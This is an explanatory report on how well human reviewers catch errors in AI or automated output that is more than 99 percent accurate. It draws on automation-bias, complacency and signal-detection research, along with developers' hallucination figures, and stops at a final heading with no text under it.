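# Do automation-bias experiments apply to AI that is more than 99 percent accurate?

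## Error rate, catch rate and what 99 percent accuracy means

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's advice when the advice is wrong, or to fail to act because the aid raised no alarm. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than the situation requires, and so missing its failures. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for people's attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

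Most automation-bias experiments used aids that were right about 70 to 95 percent of the time, but some of the AI output that people check today is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. It is hard to tell whether the experiments' findings apply to such output, partly because "accuracy" can refer to several different quantities.

### A clerk and 10,000 outputs

Suppose an AI system proposes an account for each of 10,000 invoices over a season, and a clerk approves or corrects each proposal. The error rate, p, is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. Reliability, usually called accuracy in the experimental literature, is the share that are right, or 1 minus p. At 90 percent accuracy, about 1,000 of the proposals are wrong. At 99 percent, about 100 are wrong, and at 99.9 percent, about 10.

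The clerk's own work needs further measures. The catch rate, c, is the share of the AI's errors that the clerk notices and stops. The false override rate, f, is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the clerk wrongly rejects or changes. Errors that pass review are escaped errors, and they make up p × (1 − c) of all outputs. With a catch rate of 70 percent, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic, the season looks like this:

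| Accuracy per invoice | Errors in 10,000 invoices | Errors the clerk stops | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| 99% | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 7 | 3 |

If the clerk also has a false override rate of 1 percent, then at 99 percent accuracy about 99 of the 9,900 invoices the AI coded correctly end up with a wrong account.

The accuracy of the final result is a poor guide to the catch rate. If the AI gets 99 percent of invoices right, a clerk who approves them all unread will also be 99 percent accurate but will catch none of the AI's errors.

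The cause of an escaped error is also uncertain. The clerk may have accepted a wrong account because the AI proposed it, a form of automation bias that researchers call an error of commission. If the AI also marks suspected duplicates, the clerk may have paid a duplicate because it was unmarked, which is an error of omission. The clerk may also have been complacent, skimming when the job called for reading. But some invoices are so ambiguous that a careful person working without AI would have filed them wrongly too, and a low catch rate on those is not evidence of bias.

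In inspection work, prevalence is the share of inspected items that contain what the inspector is looking for. For a clerk checking an AI's proposals for errors, prevalence is the AI's error rate, p. People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. Nobody knows beforehand which of the real proposals are wrong, so an employer who wants to measure the clerk's catch rate, c, can mix in known mistakes, called seeded errors.

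### Accuracy per what?

The clerk's figures are per invoice. Suppose instead that each of the 10,000 outputs is a report containing 50 factual claims, and that the AI is 99 percent accurate per claim. If errors are independent, about 60.5 percent of the reports (0.99^50) will be free of errors. The other 3,950 or so will contain about 5,000 wrong claims in total. At 99.9 percent accuracy per claim, about 95 percent of reports would be error-free. For 99 percent of reports to be error-free, the AI could get only about one claim in 5,000 wrong.

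In general, the chance that N parts contain no error is (1 − p)^N, where p is the error rate per part. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives an upper bound of e^(−pN), so the result depends mostly on the error rate multiplied by the number of parts. The same formula applies to AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) calculates that an agent with 99 percent accuracy per step completes 90.4 percent of ten-step tasks without a mistake, but only 36.6 percent of hundred-step tasks. At 99.9 percent accuracy per step, it completes 90.5 percent of hundred-step tasks without a mistake.

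The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a single wrong part spoils the whole. Without independence, the share of error-free reports could range from 50 percent, if every wrong claim landed in a different report, to 99 percent, if the wrong claims were all concentrated in the same few reports. The 60 percent figure lies between these limits, and only data on how a given system's errors cluster can give a better estimate.

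Face recognition software at airport gates can recognise almost every passenger and still miss someone on many flights. In 2021 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested algorithms that match travellers against a gallery of the people the airline expects on board. NIST calculated the error rate by dividing the number of searches that failed to return a person in the gallery by all searches for such people. The most accurate algorithm recognised at least 99.87 percent of passengers. In 567 simulated flights with 420 passengers each, it recognised everyone on at most 428 flights, or about 75 percent. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.13 percent per passenger, only about 58 percent of flights would have had no misses, so either the misses were concentrated on certain flights or the true error rate was below 0.13 percent, which was an upper limit.

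The error rate per part can also change as the task grows. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) checks for this by running the system on a random sample of steps and counting the failures. On the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving disks between pegs, the error rate per step barely changed as the number of disks went up. That is encouraging for the formula, but the steps of this puzzle are much more alike than the paragraphs of a legal brief.

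Whether errors are rare for the person checking also depends on the unit they judge. With the same text and the same AI, 1 percent of the items contain an error for a clerk who checks individual claims, but 40 percent do for a clerk who signs or returns whole reports. An experiment on "rare errors" therefore has to set what the reviewer judges as well as how often the AI fails.

The denominator of the error rate also matters, because some systems can decline to answer. For a person checking output, the relevant error rate is the share of given answers that are wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions. The newer model answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and gave no answer to 52 percent. The older one answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly. Of the answers given, about 54 percent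 were wrong for the newer model and 76 percent for the older.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A catch rate depends on both what the reviewer can see and how readily the reviewer objects. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. David Green and John Swets wrote the standard treatment of it, a 1966 textbook, and psychologists use the theory for any task in which someone must pick a signal out of noise.

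For each invoice, the clerk's impression of how wrong the proposed account looks can be represented as a number on a scale. In this example, correct proposals scatter around 0 and wrong ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The two groups overlap because some correct proposals look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, here 2, and measures how well the clerk can tell errors from correct output. The criterion is the point on the scale above which the clerk calls a proposal an error, which reflects how much evidence the clerk needs before objecting.

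If both groups follow the normal bell curve, moving the criterion alone has these effects on 10,000 invoices at 99 percent accuracy:

| Criterion | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors caught (of 100) | Correct invoices rejected (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 84 | about 1,570 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 50 | about 225 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.13% | 16 | about 13 |

The clerk's eyesight and knowledge of accounting are the same throughout. A person who tells correct proposals from incorrect ones quite well but hardly ever objects can have a catch rate of 16 percent, and an investigator would have to measure f as well as c to find this out. The difference matters in practice because instructions or incentives might shift a reviewer's criterion, whereas a reviewer with low sensitivity needs better evidence, such as the original invoice next to the proposal.

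*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the theory to advice from AI. It models a person as trying to tell correct advice from incorrect, with some general leaning towards accepting or rejecting it. When person and AI are about equally accurate, final decisions are most accurate if the person has no leaning. When the AI is more accurate, a leaning towards acceptance improves the accuracy of the final decisions. This is a problem for anyone who employs reviewers to catch errors, because the better the AI, the more a reviewer gains in overall accuracy by accepting freely. Accepting freely means applying a strict criterion for calling something an error, so the reviewer catches fewer errors.

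Signal detection theory assumes that the clerk looked at the invoice. A clerk who approves an invoice without reading it forms no impression of it, so neither sensitivity nor criterion describes that approval.

### Systems with measured error rates below 1 percent

Some current AI systems do have error rates this low, mostly when errors are counted over small units, such as single claims. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the testing of its GPT-5.2 models, puts the hallucination rate of GPT-5.2 Thinking with web browsing under 1 percent in each of five domains, including legal and regulatory questions, finance and tax, and current events. OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had another language model with web access look for factual errors. It measured both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers with at least one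 major error. The figure below 1 percent is almost certainly the share of claims, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that 93.9 percent of the model's answers are free of errors when it can search, so about 6 percent contain at least one.

The two error rates are consistent. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart for the earlier GPT-5, shows about seven correct claims per answer. If GPT-5.2's answers are of similar length and errors in claims are independent, 6 percent of answers containing an error corresponds to roughly 0.8 percent of claims being wrong.

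GPT-5 had already reached this range on public tests. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* gives the thinking version error rates of 0.7 and 0.8 percent on the two parts of LongFact and 1.0 percent on FActScore. Both tests break long answers into single facts and check each one. On real ChatGPT conversations, 4.5 percent of the same model's claims were wrong, so anyone who planned a review process around the LongFact figures would have met about six times as many errors as expected.

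Later figures from OpenAI are higher again, mainly because of how the company chooses its test prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that it now picks prompts on which its models are likely to fail, and that the results "do not reflect production prevalence". Published rates can also change. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI changed the hallucination rate on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2 percent to 2 percent within hours, and later changed it back.

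The developer made all of these measurements itself, using a language model as the judge. At such low rates, the judge's mistakes matter as much as the model's. If the true error rate is 0.5 percent per claim, and the judge spots 80 percent of the errors but also wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the correct claims, the measured rate is about 0.9 percent and more than half of the flagged claims are correct.

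Clinicians check AI-written medical notes as part of their job. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences of AI-written clinical notes and found hallucinations in 1.47 percent of them. Asgari and colleagues rated 44 percent of those hallucinations as significant, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or care. The rate of significant hallucinations was therefore about 0.65 percent per sentence, so whether the system's error rate is above or below 1 percent depends on which errors one counts. *Beyond human ears* attributes much of the variation in reported error rates for AI note-taking to whether researchers count only factual inaccuracies or also inconsistencies and omissions.

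If 0.65 percent of sentences contain a significant hallucination and errors are independent, about 12 percent of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, which studied a different product, found critical inaccuracies in 6 of 68 orthopaedic notes, or 8.8 percent. That figure is rough because there were so few notes, but it is similar in size.

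### What remains to be established

The calculation of escaped errors assumed that the clerk catches 70 percent of errors at 90, 99 and 99.9 percent accuracy, but the catch rate may change with accuracy. The clerk's sensitivity might stay the same while the criterion shifts. The clerk might stop reading, or practice on a reliable system might make the occasional mistake easier to notice. Experiments with less reliable aids therefore give at best indirect evidence of whether catch rates found at high error rates hold at low ones.

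It is also unclear how anyone would measure the catch rate. If the AI is 99.9 percent accurate, the clerk would see only about ten errors in a whole season, too few to distinguish a catch rate of 70 percent from one of 50 percent with any confidence.

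## What experiments with less reliable aids have found

Experimenters have mostly used aids that fail often, because a very accurate aid makes too few errors to study in a short session. An aid that is wrong in one case out of ten gives each participant several chances to catch an error within an hour or two. Some of these experiments found that people overlook the failures of an aid that usually works. Others found that people make a good aid's results worse by rejecting correct advice. Someone checking output that is more than 99 percent accurate might therefore miss its rare errors or reject correct answers.

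### Monitoring an automated system alongside other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any malfunction the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

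After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was the participants' only task, this difference disappeared, and they detected failures very efficiently whatever the routine's reliability.

The main comparison in this experiment was between constant and changing reliability, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem that better automation makes people miss more. It is still relevant to AI output, because a system whose error rate stays about the same from hour to hour resembles the constant condition. A reviewer with other duties, such as a clerk who checks invoices between phone calls and supplier queries, is in roughly the same position as the participants who became complacent. A clerk who only checks invoices is closer to the participants who only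 monitored, although half an hour in a laboratory is very different from a whole working day.

"Reliability" in this experiment meant the percentage of malfunctions that the routine detected, not the percentage of all its outputs that were correct. A routine that catches 9 of the 10 malfunctions in a 30-minute session is 90 percent reliable by this measure. But if every second in which it correctly does nothing also counts as a correct output, it has failed once in 1,800 seconds, and its accuracy is above 99.9 percent. Failures in monitoring experiments can therefore be rarer over time than the reported reliability suggests. This makes such experiments somewhat more relevant to rare errors, at least for people who watch a continuous process. The argument applies less to a clerk who makes a separate decision on every invoice.

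*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand. It also cites eye-tracking studies in which people who missed failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Two attempts to fix this by moving the monitoring task to the centre of the screen did not work, which suggests that people missed failures because they were attending to other work, not because of where the display was.

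### Several aids at once

In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) tested a wider range of reliability. Their 96 participants supervised several automated displays at once. One display was right 70 percent of the time, one 85 percent and one 95 percent. Each participant worked under both low and high workloads, and the experimenters tracked where they looked.

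Participants detected failures at about the same rate on all three displays. They also divided their gaze about equally among the displays for the whole experiment, although the worst display failed six times as often as the best. A higher workload reduced detection. Participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

Foroughi and colleagues think the result was flat because people who monitor several displays settle on a single level of trust for the whole system. The three displays averaged about 83 percent reliability, and participants may have treated each one as 83 percent reliable. If so, the experiment shows how people treat a 95 percent reliable display that sits next to worse ones. People who worked with that display alone might have checked it less, so the flat result may not mean that catch rates hold up as accuracy rises.

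*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fits this explanation, although its task was very different. In it, 36 students sorted shapes into two categories as quickly as possible, with suggestions from an automated aid. When the students worked with a good aid in one session and a poor one in another, the aid's reliability affected their performance. In a second experiment, which mixed aids of different reliability at random, reliability had less effect and people responded more to whether each suggestion was right. An office that uses one AI tool for invoices and a less accurate one for contracts could therefore catch a different share of invoice errors than an office that uses only the invoice tool, even though the invoice error rate is the same in both.

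### How readiness to follow an aid rises with its reliability

Schuler and Yang's *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors* combines results from earlier experiments on automation that raises an alarm or stays silent. It distinguishes blind compliance, which is acting on an alarm without checking the underlying information, from blind reliance, which is doing nothing when there is no alarm, also without checking. Participants in every experiment had a second task to do at the same time. Schuler and Yang screened more than 10,000 records and found 8 that met their criteria, with 68 data points.

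On average, people complied blindly with 45 percent of alarms and relied blindly on 64 percent of silences. Blind compliance rose by about 0.82 of a percentage point for each extra percentage point of alarms that were real, and blind reliance rose by about 0.89 of a point for each extra point of silences that were justified.

Schuler and Yang note that this resembles probability matching, in which people follow a source about as often as it is right. Someone who accepted a random 90 percent of a 90 percent accurate aid's answers, without checking any, would stop 10 percent of its errors by luck. Someone who accepted 99 percent of a 99 percent accurate aid's answers in the same way would stop 1 percent. People who check will do better, but the example shows how catch rates could fall along with error rates without anyone becoming careless in the ordinary sense.

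The result for silences is especially relevant to high accuracy, because even a mediocre aid's silences can be justified nearly all the time. Suppose 100 of the clerk's 10,000 invoices are duplicates, and the AI flags 50 of them with no false alarms. Of the 9,950 invoices it doesn't flag, 9,900 are not duplicates, so its silence is justified 99.5 percent of the time even though it misses half of the duplicates. If people adjust to how often silence is justified, the clerk will hardly ever check an unflagged invoice.

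Readiness to follow an aid blindly is still only indirect evidence about catch rates, and eight sets of experiments are not many. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, extends the analysis to how often people look at further information to verify the aid. Checking fell by about 0.5 of a point for alarms and 0.9 of a point for silences with each percentage point of added reliability. The difference between the two rates of decline could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

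Schuler also ran experiments in which people looked for threats in images while doing a tracking task by hand. Participants used feedback after each trial to adjust how much they checked, and moved towards the strategy that would have earned the best overall score. Some of the decline in checking was sensible, since they gave up a little accuracy in detecting threats to track better. It matters to an employer whether a clerk makes the same trade. A clerk whose manager counts invoices per hour has a reason to check less as the AI improves, and someone else may have to deal with the errors that get through.

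People also accept wrong advice more often when they must decide on each item. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 participants each completed 120 missions, choosing between two uncrewed vehicles after an automated adviser recommended one. The adviser's information was accurate on 65 percent of missions for half of the participants and on 90 percent for the other half. Participants with the more accurate adviser decided faster and more accurately, and trusted it more.

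The less reliable adviser (65 percent) led people to reject more correct advice, and the more reliable one (90 percent) was associated with accepting more wrong advice. Gegoff and colleagues also varied how much of its reasoning the adviser showed. More detail removed the extra rejections of correct advice from the less reliable adviser, but it did not reduce the acceptance of wrong advice from the more reliable one. Participants with the more reliable adviser may have been reading less of the explanations.

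### Why experimenters choose aids that are often wrong

In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), a synthesis of the literature, Wickens and Dixon estimated how unreliable an aid must be before people would do better without it. Zhang and colleagues give the threshold as a reliability of 70 to 75 percent. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people may keep depending on an aid below the threshold even when they would perform better by ignoring it. Much of the interest in this field has been in when an aid starts to help, and finding that out requires testing aids both above and below the threshold.

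Experiments on advice from AI often use similar accuracy levels. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a study of used-car prices, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) fixed the AI's accuracy at 75 percent. The AI judged each car from photographs and from its written specifications. People relied on it more when they could see that the two assessments agreed, although agreement did not indicate that the AI was right.

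| Study | Task | Participants | Share of the aid's outputs that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foroughi and colleagues, 2019 | Supervising automated displays | 96 | 70%, 85% and 95% |
| Gegoff and colleagues, 2023 | Choosing vehicles for missions | 193 | 65% and 90% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Sorting shapes (first experiment) | 36 | 50% and 82% |
| *Beyond AI advice*, 2026 | Reanalysis of ten datasets, including medical images, reviews and news | 1,229 | 77% on average |
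| Mishra and colleagues, 2026 | Judging used-car prices | 240 | 75% |

Experiments use these levels mainly because a participant who never meets an error cannot show whether they would have caught it. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, the 90 percent adviser gave each participant inaccurate information on 12 missions. At 99 percent, it would have done so on about one. To include 12 such missions, each participant would need to complete 1,200 missions at 99 percent accuracy or 12,000 at 99.9 percent. With up to a minute for each decision, that could take as long as 20 hours or 200 hours, respectively.

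Experiments that compare several conditions need even more AI errors, because each condition must include some. Mishra and colleagues kept the AI's accuracy at 75 percent both when its two assessments agreed and when they conflicted, so that any difference in people's behaviour would come from what they saw. At that accuracy, four cars in each condition are enough to include one wrong judgement. At 99 percent accuracy, each condition would need 100 cars.

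Zhang and colleagues excluded 4 of their 36 participants for being right less than half the time on difficult shapes when the good aid gave a wrong suggestion. They took this as a sign that the students were not engaging with the task. The rule is reasonable in a study of how efficiently people process information, but accepting wrong suggestions without much thought can also be automation bias. A study of catch rates that used the same rule would exclude some of the people with the lowest rates.

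### Overruling advice that is right

Research on very good aids has increasingly concentrated on the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, which this report calls a false override. *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance*, a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey, addresses this problem. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites the paper and explains the argument for general readers. When the AI is more accurate than the person, the two together usually do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. The main loss therefore comes from a high false override rate.

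The article gives several reasons why people do this. People who are legally or ethically responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and approving whatever the AI proposes feels wrong to them. People underestimate how accurate the AI is even after seeing its statistics. They may also accept advice from another person that they would dismiss from a machine.

Rieger and Manzey (2020) had people inspect X-ray images of luggage without an aid, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one, and gave them either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Time pressure never improved people's overall performance, though it might have done so by making them rely more on an accurate aid. People working with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

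In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, the aid had a sensitivity of 3 on the scale described earlier for the clerk. An aid with that sensitivity would be right about 93 percent of the time if signals and non-signals were equally common and it had no bias towards either answer. Each of its judgements came with an estimate of certainty, but people combined those judgements with their own very inefficiently, and much less efficiently than two people working together do.

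The ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* give rough rates for two mistakes, ignoring correct advice and following wrong advice. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, and people switched to the AI's answer only 34 percent of the time. In about 13 of every 100 cases, the AI was wrong and the person's first answer was right, and people kept their answer 80 percent of the time. People therefore got about 14 of every 100 cases wrong by ignoring correct advice, and fewer than 3 by following wrong advice.

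The AI was wrong in about 23 of every 100 cases, and in roughly 10 of those the person had independently made the same mistake. If people kept their answer whenever the AI agreed with them, they stopped about 10 of the 23 errors, a catch rate of around 45 percent, not 80 percent. On the same assumption, they rejected about 18 percent of the AI's correct judgements. These figures are approximate because they come from averages over very different tasks, but they show that reviewers can overrule an AI far too often and still miss more than half of its errors.

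In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber (2020) studied the effect of knowing how reliable an aid is. Their 36 participants looked for financial fraud, first alone and then with a system that highlighted the important sources of information. The experimenters randomly assigned them to four groups. They told one group that the system was 100 percent reliable, another 90 percent and another 80 percent, and gave the last group no figure.

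Only the people in the "100 percent" group followed the system consistently. Their median score rose to 100 percent correct, and they took half as long and looked at half as many sources as before. In the other groups, the system made little difference to where people looked, and people's decisions were less accurate than the system's suggestions.

With about nine people in each group, the experiment could detect only large differences, but this one was large. Somewhere between "90 percent" and "100 percent", people stopped questioning the system and started accepting its answers. Nobody was told "99 percent" or "99.9 percent". If people treat any figure below 100 as a warning, a reviewer of very accurate AI may keep checking and overruling it. If they round 99.9 up to 100, the reviewer may look at half as many sources, which would make them less likely to notice the one output in a thousand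 that is wrong.

### Extending the trends past 99 percent

Several of these results suggest that people catch fewer errors when accuracy is very high. As reliability rises, people check less and rely blindly more often, and in Gegoff and colleagues' study the more reliable adviser was associated with accepting wrong advice. The flat detection rates on Foroughi and colleagues' displays suggest otherwise, as does the efficient detection by people whose only task was monitoring. The evidence on overruling also gives some reason for optimism, since people who are quick to object will sometimes object to real errors.

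Differences in the tasks may explain part of the conflict. In the studies of complacency, people were busy with something else and could leave the automated task alone. In five of the ten datasets on advice, the same people judged the same cases both with and without the AI, so they may have had their own answer to stick to. A clerk who sees the AI's proposed account filled in, with 200 more invoices waiting, is probably more like the busy participants. If the clerk had to enter an account before seeing the AI's proposal, the evidence on overruling advice might be a better guide.

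People may also overrule the AI less as its accuracy rises, because they are less often right to do so. In the ten datasets, the AI was right in about 62 percent of disagreements, so people who overruled it were often right. Suppose that a clerk is right 95 percent of the time, the AI is right 99 percent of the time, each invoice has only two possible accounts, and the two make their mistakes independently. The AI would then be right in 84 percent of their disagreements, and at 99.9 percent accuracy in 98 percent. A clerk who learned each time who was right would have good reason to stop overruling the AI. Without that feedback, the habit could last much longer.

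Even if everyone agreed on the direction of the trend below 95 percent, its shape would still be unknown. Suppose an experiment found a catch rate of 60 percent with an aid that is right 70 percent of the time, and 50 percent with an aid that is right 95 percent of the time. The catch rate might fall in a straight line as reliability rises. Or it might fall by the same amount each time the error rate shrinks by the same factor, as it would if people responded to whether errors were twice or ten times as rare. Both rules match the invented results exactly, but they make different predictions for higher accuracy:

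| Reliability of the aid | Catch rate if it follows reliability in a straight line | Catch rate if it follows the factor by which errors shrink |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 60% |
| 85% | 54% | 56% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 48% | 41% |
| 99.9% | 48% | 28% |

At 85 percent the rules differ by about 2 percentage points, which would be hard to detect in an experiment with a hundred or so participants. At 99.9 percent they differ by 20 points. The slopes that Schuler and Yang report have the same limitation. If they continued in a straight line, raising the share of justified silences from 95 to 99.9 percent would add only about 4 points to blind reliance, because the share itself rises by only 4.9 points. This extrapolation leaves out any further effect of unjustified silences becoming 50 times rarer.

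If errors are independent, an aid that is right 95 percent of the time will make at least one error for almost every participant in a 120-item session. At 99 percent accuracy, about 30 percent of participants would see no errors, and at 99.9 percent about 89 percent would see none, so the aid would seem perfect to most people. In the experiments by Gegoff and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, participants received feedback after every trial, so they soon learned that their aid was fallible. A clerk gets no such feedback on a missed error unless a supplier or an auditor notices it months later.

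Experiments in which the aid fails only once or twice are closer to using AI that is more than 99 percent accurate, because participants have little or no experience of the aid failing when an error occurs.

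## Experiments in which the automation fails only once or twice

In a typical experiment of this kind, the automation works correctly for about half an hour and then fails once. The catch rate is the share of participants who noticed that failure, so it doesn't show how often any one person would notice. A rate of 50 percent could mean that everyone has an even chance of noticing, or that half of the people would always notice and the other half never would.

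### Two failures in 40 minutes

Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, asked 73 people to monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two mistakes, a miss (it failed to report something) and a false alarm. About 25 participants (34 percent) identified the miss, and about 49 (67 percent) identified the false alarm. With 73 participants, the true catch rate for the miss could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 46 percent.

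People overlooked the miss twice as often as the false alarm, which is close to the ratio of 2.5 in the 2019 experiment with displays of different reliability. A false alarm gives people something to check, but after a miss the screen looks much as it does when nothing is wrong. A clerk has just as little sign of a duplicate invoice that wasn't flagged. A wrong account code falls in between, since the clerk sees the proposed code but nothing marks it as doubtful.

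Participants who missed the failures trusted the automation more afterwards, while those who detected them trusted it less. This makes sense, because an unnoticed error looks like a correct output. If a clerk catches 34 percent of errors and never hears about the rest, an AI that errs 0.1 percent of the time will seem to err about 0.03 percent of the time. Reviewers who miss the most errors will therefore think most highly of the system. They may well check even less as a result, but two failures in one session are too few to show whether they do.

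Foroughi and colleagues also tracked people's eyes. In the two minutes centred on the false alarm, those who caught it had a more complex pattern of looking than those who didn't. This may have been a result of catching it rather than a cause, because the two minutes included the time just after the false alarm, when people who had noticed something wrong had a reason to look around.

Whether this automation was more than 99 percent accurate depends on what counts as an output. Two failures are an error rate below 1 percent only if the three feeds produced more than 200 events in total, which is more than one per feed every 36 seconds. For an error rate below 0.1 percent, each feed would have needed more than one event every 3.6 seconds. The failures were fairly frequent, averaging one every 20 minutes. A clerk who spends a minute on each invoice would meet an error about every 100 minutes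 at 99 percent accuracy, and about every two working days at 99.9 percent.

### Time, task complexity and trust

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman made the automation fail only once, either early or late in a 30-minute session. People were more likely to miss the failure when it came late. Nobody had seen the automation fail before, so the two groups differed mainly in how long they had watched it work.

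Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two longer studies in which participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. One test was whether they would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Monitoring was much worse when the system was about as reliable as real systems are, and it declined further as people gained experience with the system. It was also worse when the monitoring task was more complex.

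*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) is a doctoral dissertation based on the same two studies. Task complexity was among the most important influences on monitoring, and performance on the more demanding monitoring tasks kept falling with experience. This matters for AI output because some checks are much harder than others. A clerk can confirm an invoice total at a glance, but has to think about which account a mixed order of software and training belongs in.

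As reliability rose in these studies, trust rose and monitoring got worse. Higher reliability could have caused both, since people have less reason to check a reliable system and may also report more trust in it, so these results don't show that trust caused the poor monitoring. In the dissertation, though, people who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and who used it more often, were worse monitors overall.

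In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students worked on three 30-minute scenarios of simulated air traffic control, in which they had to keep aircraft from coming too close to each other. The automation handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and missed 6. In contrast to the findings above, participants resolved more of the missed conflicts when they trusted the automation more than they usually did. They resolved fewer when they were more fatigued or had a heavier workload.

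Feedback may be one reason for the difference. In the air traffic experiment, an alarm sounded whenever a participant let two aircraft get too close, so people learned about every conflict they had missed. With that feedback, trust might rise partly because things really are going well. Foroughi and colleagues' participants could grow more trusting because they had failed to notice something. But the evidence is inconsistent even within one laboratory, since an earlier experiment by Griffiths and colleagues linked a rise in trust to slower responses. An employer could not safely use a reviewer's stated trust in an AI tool to predict how often that person will catch its errors.

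### Knowing when a failure is likely

People catch a single failure more often if they have reason to expect it. *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) also used simulated air traffic control, with automation that missed one conflict. The experimenters told participants how reliable to expect the automation to be, and for some the expected level changed during the task. Participants detected the failure more often when they expected low reliability at the time than when they expected high reliability. The automation had not failed before then, so their actual experience of it was the same in both cases.

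This result is more encouraging than most findings on training and instructions. Unlike a general reminder to stay alert, the instructions in this experiment included some information about when the automation was likely to fail. A firm could similarly tell the clerk that the AI codes routine purchases almost perfectly but makes most of its errors on invoices in foreign currencies. If this advice were wrong, though, the clerk might check the routine purchases even less and miss the errors there.

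In Bowden and colleagues' experiment, participants' trust in the automation rose steadily until it failed. They also reported less workload with automation, but they did no better on the parts of the job that remained manual, and they felt less engaged. An employer who brings in an accurate AI tool so that staff can concentrate on difficult cases shouldn't assume that they will do so without prompting.

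### Automation that points and automation that acts

*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 192 participants had one of two kinds of automated help with air traffic conflicts, or both. One kind highlighted aircraft in conflict or close to it and left the participant to act. The other resolved conflicts without the participant. The automation failed once.

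The researchers compared each group with people who had only the automation that resolved conflicts, and for whom that automation failed. The results were as follows:

| Help available | What failed | Share who missed the failure, compared with automatic resolution alone |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |
| Both | Automatic resolution only | 8 points lower |

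If the four groups were of equal size, each had 48 people, so 42 points is about 20 people and 8 points is about 4. The harm from a failed highlight is therefore much better established than the benefit from a working one, although participants whose highlighting still worked also detected the failure 23.6 seconds sooner. Bowden and colleagues think participants relied too much on the highlighting to tell them where to look.

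Griffiths and colleagues compared very similar kinds of help in their experiment with six failures. There, people with highlighting were faster than people with automatic resolution to deal with the conflicts that the automation had missed. Six failures may have taught the people with highlighting to look beyond the highlighted aircraft, which people who meet only one failure cannot learn in time. The comparison between the two experiments is only suggestive, because this one measured speed and the other measured misses. But if it holds, the design that works better when automation fails a fifth of the time may be the worse one when it almost never fails. Many AI tools for reviewing documents also highlight the passages that seem doubtful, and a reader who looks only at those will miss any error outside them.

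### Pilots and unexpected events

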